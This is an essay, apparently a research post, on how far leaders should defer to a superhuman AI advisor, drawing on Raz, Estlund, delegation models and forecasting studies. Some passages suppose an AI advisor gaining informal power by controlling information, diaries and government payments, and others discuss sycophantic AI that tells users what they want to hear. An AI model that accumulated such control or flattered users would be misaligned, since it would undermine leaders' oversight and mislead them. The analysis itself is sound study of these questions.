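An AI advisor would control information more than any vizier could, because it can read every file in every ministry and the leader may see only its summary. It also makes nearly every leader weak in Weber's sense, since even a very able president is an amateur beside a superhuman expert. It is less clear whether an AI would control access to the leader. An AI that only writes briefs does not decide who meets the president, but one that also sorts the correspondence and plans the diary nearly does.

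Competing advisors are one of the main safeguards that people propose, but whether an AI advisor has rivals depends on what the government buys. Bismarck needed a royal order to stop ministers from bringing the monarch advice that Bismarck had not seen. If copies of one model draft the papers in every ministry, the president will get advice from the same model in all of them without anyone ordering it.

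Unlike the mayors, an AI advisor has no estates or cavalry, and in law its tenure lasts only as long as its contract. But it could gradually gain control over government money if governments hand routine operations to AI agents, as the UAE plans to. A minister who could no longer make payments without these agents would be a little closer to the position of the Merovingian kings, who depended on the mayors for an allowance.

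Dependence alone would not give the AI power. Weber pointed out that slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power. A system that never threatens to stop working gains no power from being needed, although the company that owns it might gain a good deal.

The comparison with human advisors also fails in several places, and only some of the differences are reassuring. Pepin had sons to provide for, whereas an AI has no family. Machiavelli's prediction assumes an ambitious servant, which an AI advisor may or may not be. But his remedies assume a human servant too. *The Prince* advises giving a minister honours and riches, so that he wants no more, and making him see that he cannot stand alone. It is hard to see what a government could offer an AI in place of riches, and it can't frighten one with execution, the fate of Kara Mustafa. Machiavelli's other safeguard was a prince who could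 tell good advice from bad without being brilliant himself, which becomes harder as the gap in ability between advisor and prince grows.

Running as many copies could make an AI advisor harder to remove than a human one, but it could also give more people access to its advice. The Kaiser removed Bismarck by accepting one resignation letter, whereas removing an AI from thirty ministries could take years. Schmitt's antechamber mattered because only a few people could have access to the ruler or the expert. Parliament, the courts and the opposition could all use the same AI as the cabinet, so the cabinet would lose the advantage that Weber's officials had over a badly informed parliament.

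Bismarck fell because he stayed on as chancellor under a new monarch, Wilhelm II. Elected leaders change every few years, so an AI advisor would repeatedly face a different leader who might switch it off. Each leader would also be new to the job, while the system would have advised the last four presidents and processed every file.

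## How often could a leader sensibly overrule a better advisor?

A leader who nearly always defers to a better advisor may be weak, or may be right to defer. Simple arithmetic shows how often a sensible leader would disagree with such an advisor, and how often they should overrule it when they disagree.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose an AI advisor gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right and the leader gets 70% right, where each question has a correct answer, such as whether a new tax will raise a billion dollars in its first year. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the leader still gets 70% right on the questions that the advisor gets wrong.

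The leader and the advisor disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The advisor alone is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of cases, and the leader alone in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. They therefore disagree in 32% of cases, and the advisor is right in about 89% of those (28.5/32).

A president who received thirty recommendations a week would disagree with nine or ten of them and be right in one of those disagreements. If the president could tell which one, the government would be right 98.5% of the time instead of 95%. Without a way to tell, the most accurate policy is to follow the advisor every time. Overruling the advisor in a fifth of the disagreements, picked at random, would lower the government's accuracy to 90%.

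If the advisor is right 99% of the time, it is right in about 98% of its disagreements with the president. The president would then be right and the advisor wrong about once every five weeks.

The leader's disagreement is still informative. The chance that the 95% advisor is wrong rises to 11% when the leader disagrees with it, and falls to about 2% when the leader agrees. An 11% chance of error is a good reason to ask the advisor to reconsider. It can also be a good reason to refuse, because some mistakes are worse than others. If the advisor recommends war, and wrongly starting one would do twenty times as much harm as wrongly holding back, the leader should hold back even though the advisor is probably right.

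### What would justify an override

In a disagreement, the odds in favour of the 95% advisor are 28.5 to 3.5, or about 8 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling it makes sense only when the leader has new evidence that is more than eight times as likely to appear if the leader is right as if the advisor is. Against a 99% advisor, the evidence must be more than 42 times as likely. Suppose the AI recommends withdrawing a bill because it will fail, but the opposition leader has just privately promised the president to vote for it. That promise could be strong enough to pass either threshold, while a newspaper column agreeing with the president would not be.

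Average accuracy also hides large differences between topics. A leader who is right 70% of the time overall might be right 97% of the time about what the governing party will accept. On those questions, the leader would be right in 63% of disagreements with an advisor that is 95% accurate. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives a central role to how well people can tell when they are right, and also stresses how far human and machine errors coincide.

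A leader and an AI that read the same reports are unlikely to make independent errors, and even less likely to if the leader mostly reads the AI's summaries. The table keeps the advisor at 95% and the leader at 70%, and changes only how often both are wrong.

| | They disagree | Advisor right when they disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 35% | 86% | 0% |
| Independent errors | 32% | 89% | 1.5% |
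| Leader shares all the advisor's errors | 25% | 100% | 5% |

The advisor is right in at least six of every seven disagreements, however much its errors overlap with the leader's. If the leader shares all of the advisor's errors, every override is a mistake, but the leader's approval is also useless as a check. Scott Alexander describes a real case of shared error in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. The agreement between the two forecasts would have reassured anyone who compared them, although Alexander (2026) notes that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

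These odds don't apply to disputes about aims. Suppose the AI recommends closing a shipyard because its subsidy would raise national income more if spent elsewhere, and the president wants to keep the shipyard's town alive. They can accept the same forecast and still disagree, and the president can overrule every such recommendation without making a factual mistake. Real disagreements often mix aims and facts, and a president who doubts the forecast may prefer to cite the town's survival as the reason. To separate the two, the president can ask the AI to take the aim of saving the town as given and recommend again. If it still recommends closure, perhaps because the town would do better with a different employer, the remaining dispute is about facts and the odds of 8 to 1 apply again.

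### Why good advice discourages study

The 70% depends on how much work the leader does. Aghion and Tirole modelled how a leader chooses that amount. In their model, a leader and an advisor face several projects that look alike at first, and some are harmful enough that neither wants to pick blindly. With some effort, the leader has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the advisor has probability e.

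An informed leader chooses their own favourite project, which is worth B to them. An uninformed leader approves whatever an informed advisor proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The advisor therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Its proposal is worth αB to the leader on average, where α is the chance that both prefer the same project. If g(E) is the cost of the leader's effort, the leader's expected gain is

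EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The leader studies until the burden of a little more study equals its benefit, which happens when g′(E) = B(1 − αe). The right-hand side is the value of being informed (B) minus what the leader could expect from the advisor anyway (αeB). As the advisor becomes better informed or more trustworthy, this difference shrinks, so the leader studies less.

Suppose g(E) = ½BE², so that the leader is informed with probability E = 1 − αe, where e is the probability that the adviser is informed and α is the probability that the adviser shares the leader's preference. With a human adviser who is informed 60% of the time and shares the leader's preference 70% of the time, the leader has good reason to study and is informed on 58% of decisions, while the adviser has real authority over 25%. If the adviser is instead an AI that is informed 95% of the time and shares the leader's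 preference 90% of the time, the leader is informed on only 14.5% of decisions, and the AI has real authority over 81%.

In the model, a leader can lose most of their real authority and be much better off. This leader's gain, net of effort, rises from 0.59B to 0.87B, so they are not being lazy. They approve something other than their own favourite on about 8% of decisions in both cases.

Aghion and Tirole assume that the leader knows α, but a leader may trust the AI too much. If the leader believes α is 0.9 and it is really 0.5, the gain falls to 0.54B, less than with the human adviser. A leader who knew the true figure would study more and get 0.61B, so the AI would still be worth having. But a leader who is informed about only one decision in seven has few chances to discover the mistake.

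The model also suggests that a busy leader gains most from studying a proposal when a lot is at stake and when the advisor's preferences are most likely to differ from the leader's. Even an uninformed leader has some leverage, because they can refuse to approve a proposal until the advisor proves it isn't harmful. This works only if the leader can verify the proof, which may be difficult with a superhuman advisor.

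A boss with human subordinates has one reason not to study much. In the model, subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects, and Aghion and Tirole concluded that in a sense the best organisations always have an overloaded boss. An AI presumably works just as hard whether or not anyone follows its advice, so a leader gains no extra initiative from it by staying ignorant.

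Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, asked when an AI would need formal control over a firm's managers, which would let it impose its choices rather than only recommend them. In one example, the managers accept the AI's view 85% of the time on supply chains, where data are plentiful, and 40% of the time on entering a new market. Leaving aside gains from better coordination, control is worth about twice as much in the second case, because the managers would mostly have followed the AI's recommendations on supply chains anyway. The AI therefore needs formal authority least where its analysis is strongest, and most in intermediate cases, where its analysis is good enough to be useful but doesn't yet convince people.

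Gans calls the paper a thought experiment, and its percentages are assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to governments. Where an AI's advice is best, a leader would rarely have good reason to overrule it. Denying the AI formal power there would therefore lose little of the benefit of its advice, but would also do little to restrain it.

### Replacing your judgment or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about what people should believe when someone more reliable contradicts them. Preemptionists, such as Linda Zagzebski, think the authority's judgment should replace your own reasons. They argue that if the authority has been right more often than you, giving any weight to your own reasons will make you less accurate. Joseph Raz makes a better-known argument of this kind about what people should do.

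In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that the usual objections to preemptionism, the view that an expert's judgment should replace your own reasoning, are stronger for AI. An excellent system can still miss a reason its user has, but people impressed by its record will assume it has considered everything. An AI also does not show the hesitation and self-doubt that help people notice when a human expert is out of their depth. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis ends up understanding less about the patient.

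Under Lange's middle position, with the AI's output as one reason among others, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

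In practice this differs less from preemptionism than it sounds. Suppose a leader who weighs all the evidence correctly disagrees with an advisor who is right 95% of the time. The leader's own opinion lowers the odds that the advisor is right from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1, so the leader still does what the AI recommends. Even the last of Lange's conditions may not hold for long. As Lange suggests, the president can tell the AI about the opposition's private promise and ask it to reconsider, and then the AI has the evidence too.

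Giving some weight to the weaker source can improve accuracy, so the preemptionists are wrong that any weight on it lowers accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that predicted events less accurately than the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on such events. Combining its forecasts with the consensus still gave more accurate predictions than the consensus alone, because the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price lacked. A president's opinion could add information in the same way. But the gain came from combining two sets of probabilities, which is different from a president rejecting a brief because it feels wrong.

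Lange hopes that conditional deference will maintain human experts' skills, since they have to stay alert for exceptions. Aghion and Tirole's equation gives a reason to doubt this, because staying alert takes effort and the leader gains less from that effort as the advisor improves.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The 95% and 70% figures are assumptions. Forecasting contests come closest to measuring the real gap on political questions, because people and AI systems give probabilities for events that nobody can look up yet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that political experts barely beat random guessing. He later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better.

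*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives recent scores on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who called everything 50-50 would score 50. Ordinary people average 62.8, superforecasters 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. AI has caught up with the best humans on this test, but both still score closer to 50 than to 100.

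The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that a system from the company Cassi AI had, for the first time, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison. The company has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but several of its points are fair. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Many of the questions could be settled from a sports database, unlike those that decision-makers usually ask. The AI systems may also have relied on the market prices they could see. According to Dominus (2026), none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten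 those prices by August.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest with fresh human forecasts on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. Humans still took the top four individual places. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. In a separate Metaculus contest, a bot was in first place in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reversed a year-old view that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions.

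On this evidence, AI is clearly better than most people at predicting events and about as good as the best. That gap is much smaller than the one between an advisor who is right 95% of the time and a leader who is right 70% of the time. If the advisor is right 70% of the time and the leader 60%, with independent errors, they disagree on 46% of questions, and the leader is right in 39% of those disagreements. The leader could then justifiably overrule the advisor on evidence that is just over one and a half times as likely if the leader is right as if the advisor is.

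Leaders also need harder, conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if they raise a tax compared with what will happen if they don't. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. They have started to study cause and effect with a computer strategy game because a player, unlike a government, can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

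### What happens when people choose when to overrule

A human who knows less than the AI can still improve its decisions by overruling it at the right moments, but in experiments people usually fail to do this. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses that the result depended on which was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the human was better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

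*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis, finds much the same with many more experiments. Humans with AI do better than humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the human or the AI is better alone. Results vary widely between experiments, so a well-designed arrangement might do better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways the human can do harm. People accept wrong advice because the system seems authoritative, reject correct advice they don't understand, and grow less watchful after a long run of good results. Human chess players had come to make their programs' results worse in much the same way.

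These experiments score decisions against a standard of performance, so they provide little evidence about a leader who overrules an AI to pursue a different aim. Harford adds that people can gain from making a forecast even if a machine would have made a better one. Planning for several possible futures brings experts and decision-makers together to think about what might happen, and a leader who only reads the machine's probability misses that.

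### Mathematics and politics

In mathematics, AI has solved problems that the best humans had failed to solve for decades, and a computer can check a proof line by line. A president would have no sensible reason to overrule a checked proof. Political decisions can't be checked this way. The effects of a pension reform, for example, may take twenty years to appear, and people will still disagree about whether the result was good. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI's skill on precise questions extends to vaguer, long-range ones.

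Slow feedback also makes it hard for a leader to know how good the advisor is. Suppose that by the end of a president's term, twenty major recommendations have had a clear result, and the AI was right on nineteen. That is 95%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to more than 99%, and how readily the president should overrule the advisor depends on where it falls in that range. If the advisor is right 75% of the time, it is right in only 56% of its disagreements with a leader who is right 70% of the time, and the president could overrule it on fairly slight evidence. If it is right 99% of the time, it is right in about 98% of those disagreements, and the president should almost never overrule it on a question of fact.

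## Does better advice create a duty to follow it?

A president who would be wrong in most disagreements with an AI advisor has a practical reason to follow its advice, but not necessarily a duty to. If presidents had such a duty, the AI would have authority over them even though no law gave it any, and it would be more than an advisor. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory that comes closest to supporting such a duty.

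### Raz's service conception

Raz asked how anyone can have a duty to submit to another person's judgment. Under his service conception of authority, an authority is justified by helping those who follow it act on the reasons they already have. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina.

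- Under the dependence thesis, an authority should decide mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The board should therefore consider the members' interest in a well-run marina.
- The normal justification thesis is the main test. Someone normally has authority over you if you would probably act better on your own reasons by treating their directives as binding than by working out what to do yourself. The board passes if it judges the risks of water toys better than the members do.
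- The independence condition requires that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for yourself. Few members mind who decides about water toys, but most people would want to choose their own spouse even if someone else would choose better.
- Under the preemption thesis, a justified directive replaces the reasons that the authority has already weighed. Raz compared it to a court's verdict, which the parties cannot reopen. A member who still thinks inflatable slides are harmless should leave theirs at home.

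In his 2006 article *The Problem of Authority*, Raz revised the theory and spelled out a further condition. People must be able to find out by reasonable inquiry that the authority passes these tests, because otherwise they obey it haphazardly.

In this theory, authority varies by person and topic. Raz gives the example of a pharmacologist who knows too much about drugs to gain from deferring to the law on drug safety, but who should still defer to it on other matters. An AI advisor could have authority over a president on tax forecasts but not on the mood of the governing party.

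### The argument for the AI's authority

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, opposes rule by experts, but first gives the best argument he can that expertise creates a duty to obey. Suppose a passenger on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation, so he tells you how. You have a duty to try to save the passenger, and the best way is to follow the doctor's orders. So you ought to do what he tells you, because he tells you to.

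A similar argument applies to a president with a superhuman AI advisor:

1. The president has duties to the citizens, such as protecting their lives and spending their money well.
2. The AI bases its recommendations on those duties, as the dependence thesis requires.
3. The president would fulfil the duties better by treating the recommendations as binding than by deciding unaided.
4. A president's wish to make up their own mind counts for little when other people's lives are at stake.
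5. The AI's record allows the president to know all this.
6. The recommendations therefore bind the president, and replace the president's own view of each question.

If this argument is right, a president could hire an advisor and come under its authority because its advice was good, without anyone intending it. The argument is harder to dismiss than it looks because its third and fourth steps are plausible for a good enough AI.

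### Advice and orders

One reply is that an AI advisor never claims to bind anyone. Raz himself thought that an authority appeals to a duty to obey when it gives instructions, and a recommendation involves no such appeal. But a government could relabel the recommendations as instructions, and it would be odd if that alone changed the president's duties.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall has a better reply, which *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) sets out. Suppose a financial expert tells you how to save for retirement, and she passes Raz's main test for authority because you would do best by treating her directives as binding. You'd be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to your obedience. Darwall concluded that passing the test is not enough for authority.

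Raz agreed that the expert lacks authority, but denied that she passes the test. Once she has named the best pension fund and you believe her, you know as much as she does about which fund to choose. You can act on your own belief, so you gain nothing further by obeying. Raz thought expertise supports a right to direct people only when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination.

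Most of what an AI advisor does is give people information, which they can believe without obeying anyone. If the AI tells a president that a tax will raise a billion dollars, and the president believes it, there is no instruction left to follow. But when people need to coordinate, a directive can give them a new reason to act. As Peter (2019) explains in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, drivers already have a reason to use the same side of the road, and a directive that picks the left turns it into a reason to drive on the left. Suppose an AI sends five ministries a joint plan for a flood, and the transport minister sees a better use for the ministry's trucks. The other ministries are relying on the plan, so moving the trucks would leave a town without food. The minister now has a reason to leave the trucks there because the plan assigned them there.

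Usually a prime minister would approve and issue the plan, so the authority would be the prime minister's. If each ministry got used to following the AI's plans because all the others did, the AI would have something close to authority in Raz's sense. The ministries might also start to feel obliged to follow the plans. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that people's belief in an AI's competence could give it informal authority, so that pupils with an AI teacher might feel a duty to obey it in its own right and not only as the school's proxy.

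### Standing to command

A person can give excellent directions without having the standing to give them. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams gives the example of a stranger who walks up to a smoker in the street and says "Stop smoking!" The stranger is right about the smoker's health, but the smoker will probably, and reasonably, take offence. Adams concludes that a theory of authority has to explain who may demand deference as well as when it is rational to defer. A colleague may have reasons as good as your boss's for wanting you at a meeting, but only your boss can require you to attend.

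Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, objects to Raz's theory on the grounds that being smarter doesn't give anyone a right to tell other people what to do. Hershovitz (2011), also criticizing Raz, argues in *The Role of Authority* that being able to play the role of an authority does not make someone an authority. A brilliant surgeon, for example, can't walk into another hospital and take over an operation. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) defends Raz against Himma's charge that the theory sets no real limits on authority, since Raz did limit an authority's jurisdiction, although "reluctantly and equivocally".

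Darwall thinks nobody can bind you unless you are accountable to them. In his view, a government can rank above its citizens if that ranking rests on people's accountability to one another, and an election is one way to provide that. Nobody has given an AI advisor this kind of standing over a president. Peter answers that people can also hold themselves accountable to the truth. We can blame someone for ignoring evidence in front of them and for acting badly as a result. This seems right, but the people entitled to blame the president would be citizens, not the advisor.

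Some of the dispute is about what "practical authority" means. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) proposes a much thinner definition, on which it is just normative authority about actions instead of beliefs. An AI whose recommendations reliably showed what a president ought to do might have authority in that sense without any right to give orders.

In the plane example, if you ignore the doctor's instructions and the passenger dies, you have wronged the passenger. If the doctor takes back his orders, you still have to do your best for the passenger, whereas a soldier has no duty to carry out an order that an officer has cancelled. The duty to follow the doctor therefore comes from what you owe the passenger. Similarly, a president could have a duty to do what an AI recommends because of what the president owes the citizens, even if the AI had no right to demand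 it.

### Knowing that the tests are met

The fifth step in the argument was that a president can know that the AI passes Raz's tests. Placani gives three reasons to doubt this. First, the tests may show only that it is useful to act as if the AI had authority, not that it has any, though Raz could reply that there is nothing more to having authority than this. Second, the value of getting something right sometimes can't be compared with the value of deciding it for yourself, and Raz admitted that there may then be no answer to whether you are under an authority. Third, Raz never fully explained what counts as acting on the right reasons, so people with different values would test the same AI against different standards.

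Viehoff argues that following an expert helps only if you are better at identifying the expert than at judging the question yourself. Identifying the expert is often easy. Most people can tell whether shoes fit without being able to make them, and two patients who disagree about medicine can agree on which doctor cures more people. But on moral questions, you can check someone's record only against your own moral views. People who disagree about morality would therefore pick different experts, and none of those experts could have authority over the whole country.

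The doctor on the plane doesn't face this difficulty because you already have a duty to save the passenger, and he only has to know how to restart a heart. Political decisions have to take everything into account, including how to balance one group's needs against another's. An AI's record on tax revenue is therefore a reason to defer to it on tax revenue, but a much weaker reason to defer to it on whether the tax is fair.

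In a footnote, Viehoff suggests a way to test an advisor's judgment, even on moral questions. If you often disagree with someone when you are rushed but usually agree with them once you have had time to think, you have evidence that they judge better than you do under time pressure. A president could record hurried disagreements with the AI and reconsider them a month later. The president would have to reconsider them without the AI's help, since a superhuman advisor might be persuasive even when it is wrong.

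On Raz's argument, a more capable AI has a stronger claim to be followed, because the president is more likely to do better by following it. But Rost notes that Raz limited his theory to cases where people can independently evaluate the authority's performance, which becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. The president can still check forecasts against results. With other advice, the AI could have the qualities that would justify its authority, but the president would have no reliable way to know that.

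### A habit of following

In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley (2023) argues that preemption is too strict. Suppose a government has banned travel between districts during a pandemic, for good reasons. You live at the edge of one district, and a seriously ill relative a few streets away, in the next one, cannot get proper care. A waiver would take too long. You're no expert on epidemics, so Raz's tests seem to give the government authority over you, and strict preemption would then keep you at home. Quigley's objection is that people often know something that makes a rule wrong in a particular case, and nobody can list those cases in advance. To decide whether the rule applies this time, people have to weigh the reasons that preemption tells them to set aside.

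Quigley proposes a habit of obedience instead. It works automatically most of the time, which saves effort and can reduce bias, but warning signs can interrupt it and make the person think. Quigley applies Raz's own standard here, looking for the disposition that would lead people to act best on their reasons.

Quigley's argument applies only in part to an AI advisor. Laws have to be general, so a legislature can't write an exception for every family at a district boundary. An AI can tailor its recommendation to one decision, and the president can tell it whatever it has missed. The warning signs would still matter when the president can't share what they know with the AI, or when a recommendation looks morally outrageous. Usually following the AI, with these exceptions, seems a better policy for a president than strict obedience. Under either policy, though, the president might sign all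 thirty recommendations in an ordinary week.

### What makes you boss?

Estlund's argument about the "expert/boss fallacy" applies even to an AI that is known to be right. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know which ones are better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate on a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens never consented to their government.

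Knowledge justifies power only with a further principle, such as that whoever knows best may rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund tested that principle on religion. If it were true and Catholicism were correct, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else, which few people would accept. Replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument. Estlund argues instead that expertise can justify power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from a wide range of reasonable viewpoints, including mistaken ones. A citizen might reasonably suspect that an economics education brings some moral bias that nobody has yet thought to check for, and could reasonably suspect the same of an AI's training.

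In an exchange with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that majorities boss people about too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), and added that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "Because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

Estlund's book compares democracy to a jury. A guilty verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, partly because trials are better than chance at finding the truth. In his view, democracy is the most accurate procedure that people with different reasonable views can accept, though an expert might be more accurate. The weak point is the distinction between reasonable and unreasonable views, which critics doubt anyone can draw in a principled way. Viehoff's argument about identifying moral experts reaches a similar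 conclusion without needing that distinction.

Estlund's argument is about who may rule citizens, so it gives less support to a leader who ignores good advice. It implies that knowing best doesn't entitle the AI to govern, but it doesn't settle how a leader who has the right to govern should treat the AI's advice. Estlund gives the example of an unjustly high tax. If a proper democratic process produced the tax, the person taxed has to pay it but has still suffered an injustice. In the same way, a leader's decision can bind citizens and also wrong them.

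### A health minister says no

Suppose a health minister can fund only one programme. The AI advisor recommends home blood-pressure checks for everyone over 50, which it estimates would save 900 lives over five years. The minister instead keeps six small rural emergency departments open, which the AI estimates will save 200. The AI's past estimates have been close to the actual results, and nobody has found a mistake in these.

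A man who refuses blood-pressure tablets against his doctor's advice mostly risks his own life, and the independence condition gives him room to choose badly. The minister is more like the trustee of a child's inheritance, who may not gamble with it as they might with their own savings. A minister's personal wish to decide independently is a poor reason to let 700 more people die. This makes Raz's argument stronger for officials than for private people. Whether the minister wrongs anyone depends on the reason for refusing:

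- The minister may doubt the estimate but have no evidence that the AI lacked. Against an advisor with such a good record, this is probably a mistake, and the people it kills were owed more than a hunch.
- One of the six departments may be in the minister's own constituency. Favouring it would be wrong without any AI, but the AI's estimate makes it harder to plead ignorance.
- The minister may know that the nurses who would run the checks are about to strike. Refusing could then be right, although the minister should first ask the AI to reconsider.
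- The government may have won an election on a promise to keep everyone within half an hour of emergency care.

Only the last of these is a democratic reason. The minister's job is to pursue aims that the public has chosen, and saving the most lives is only one possible aim. The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, which Rost summarises as the requirement that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If rural voters won an election on local hospitals, then lost the hospitals because an AI gave less weight to distance, they could hardly recognise that their votes had counted equally. Viehoff (2014) similarly argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that disobeying a democratic law can disrespect fellow citizens who had an equal say in it. The independence condition therefore still matters in government, but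 there it protects the public's interest in choosing its own aims.

Voters who thought keeping the promise would lead to 50 deaths have not clearly agreed to 700, so the minister should publish the estimate. The promise also covers only the aim, not the method. If the AI found that air ambulances could keep everyone within half an hour of care and leave enough money for the blood-pressure checks, the minister could not cite the election as a reason to refuse. Peter goes further and argues that ignoring available expertise can make a decision illegitimate. But she thinks political issues such as abortion, climate change and social services soon raise questions that expertise can't settle, and that authority then has to come from procedures through which people hold one another accountable.

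### Power exercised through AI

Following the AI also needs a justification, because its recommendation would affect people who never asked for its advice. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others, by shaping what they can know, what they can have and what options they face. Lazar argues that this power is justified only if it serves good ends and the right people exercise it by the right procedure, because any power of some people over others raises objections based on freedom, equality and collective self-determination.

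During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps needed a Bluetooth protocol developed by Google and Apple to work well on phones. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that, even if the companies struck the right balance, the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

If the health minister accepts the AI's plan, the plan serves a good end, since it saves 700 more lives. The procedure could be fair if rural residents can find out the reasons and contest them. It is less clear whether the right person decided. The AI's recommendation contains a judgment about how many lives saved justify a longer drive to hospital. If that judgment came from the AI's training and the minister never considered it, the people who trained the AI made that decision for the country, much as Google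 and Apple did.

### Consulting, explaining and obeying

Ministers plausibly have a duty to consult a superhuman advisor when lives depend on the decision and the system has a good record on similar questions. Asking takes little effort, and a minister who doesn't ask takes a risk with other people's lives for no good reason. An emergency or an untested system could excuse not asking.

Ministers also owe the public an explanation when they override the advice. A minister who disputes the facts should give evidence, and one who is pursuing a different aim should say so and say who chose it. Voters can judge "We promised this at the election, and we accept that more people will die", but they can't judge "I was not convinced". If only refusals need an explanation, though, a busy minister will find it easier to agree. Requiring a sentence or two for acceptances as well would reduce that pressure.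 The minister who approves the blood-pressure checks, for example, would have to say why the lives saved outweigh the longer journeys.

Raz's argument does not establish a general duty to obey the AI, because most political recommendations depend partly on a choice among aims, and the AI's record cannot validate that choice. A narrower duty is possible. Viehoff accepts that if a democracy has already required its citizens to minimise the spread of a disease, and obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to do it, the scientist may have authority on that question. A legislature could similarly decide that donor kidneys should go where they will add the most years of life, and require the health minister to follow an AI's ranking of patients. The minister's duty to obey the ranking would then come from the statute, which the legislature could repeal, and in Hobbes's terms the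 AI would no longer be giving counsel.

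## Do decision-makers follow AI advice in fact?

Leaders can follow AI advice too readily or too selectively. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. For example, a minister might approve an AI's flood plan even though an engineer has just reported that a bridge in the plan is closed. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice only when it fits what one already believes. Another minister might accept the AI's figures when they support a road she has promised and ignore them when they don't. A sycophantic AI, which tends to tell users what they want to hear, would give her unwelcome advice less often.

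Most experiments on these habits involve members of the public. Fewer involve people with some authority, such as judges, doctors and executives, and none involves a head of government.

### Ordinary users

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Participants then saw an AI-recommended portfolio and could revise their own. Half of them, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio, and the rest saw a cautious one. The gap between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. For example, if one recommendation had put 60% of the money into risky funds and the other 20%, the groups would have ended up about 15 percentage points apart instead of 40.

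Four in five participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of these moved towards the AI's portfolio, but on average only about halfway. People tend to treat human advice the same way. It isn't clear that the participants should have gone further, because the advice came from models of spring 2024, and which portfolio they saw made no detectable difference to their return relative to risk. Leaders also can't always go halfway, because some decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty, are yes or no.

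*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour. The study covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to give to someone else or how to forecast the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. But people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the AI to drive people further apart.

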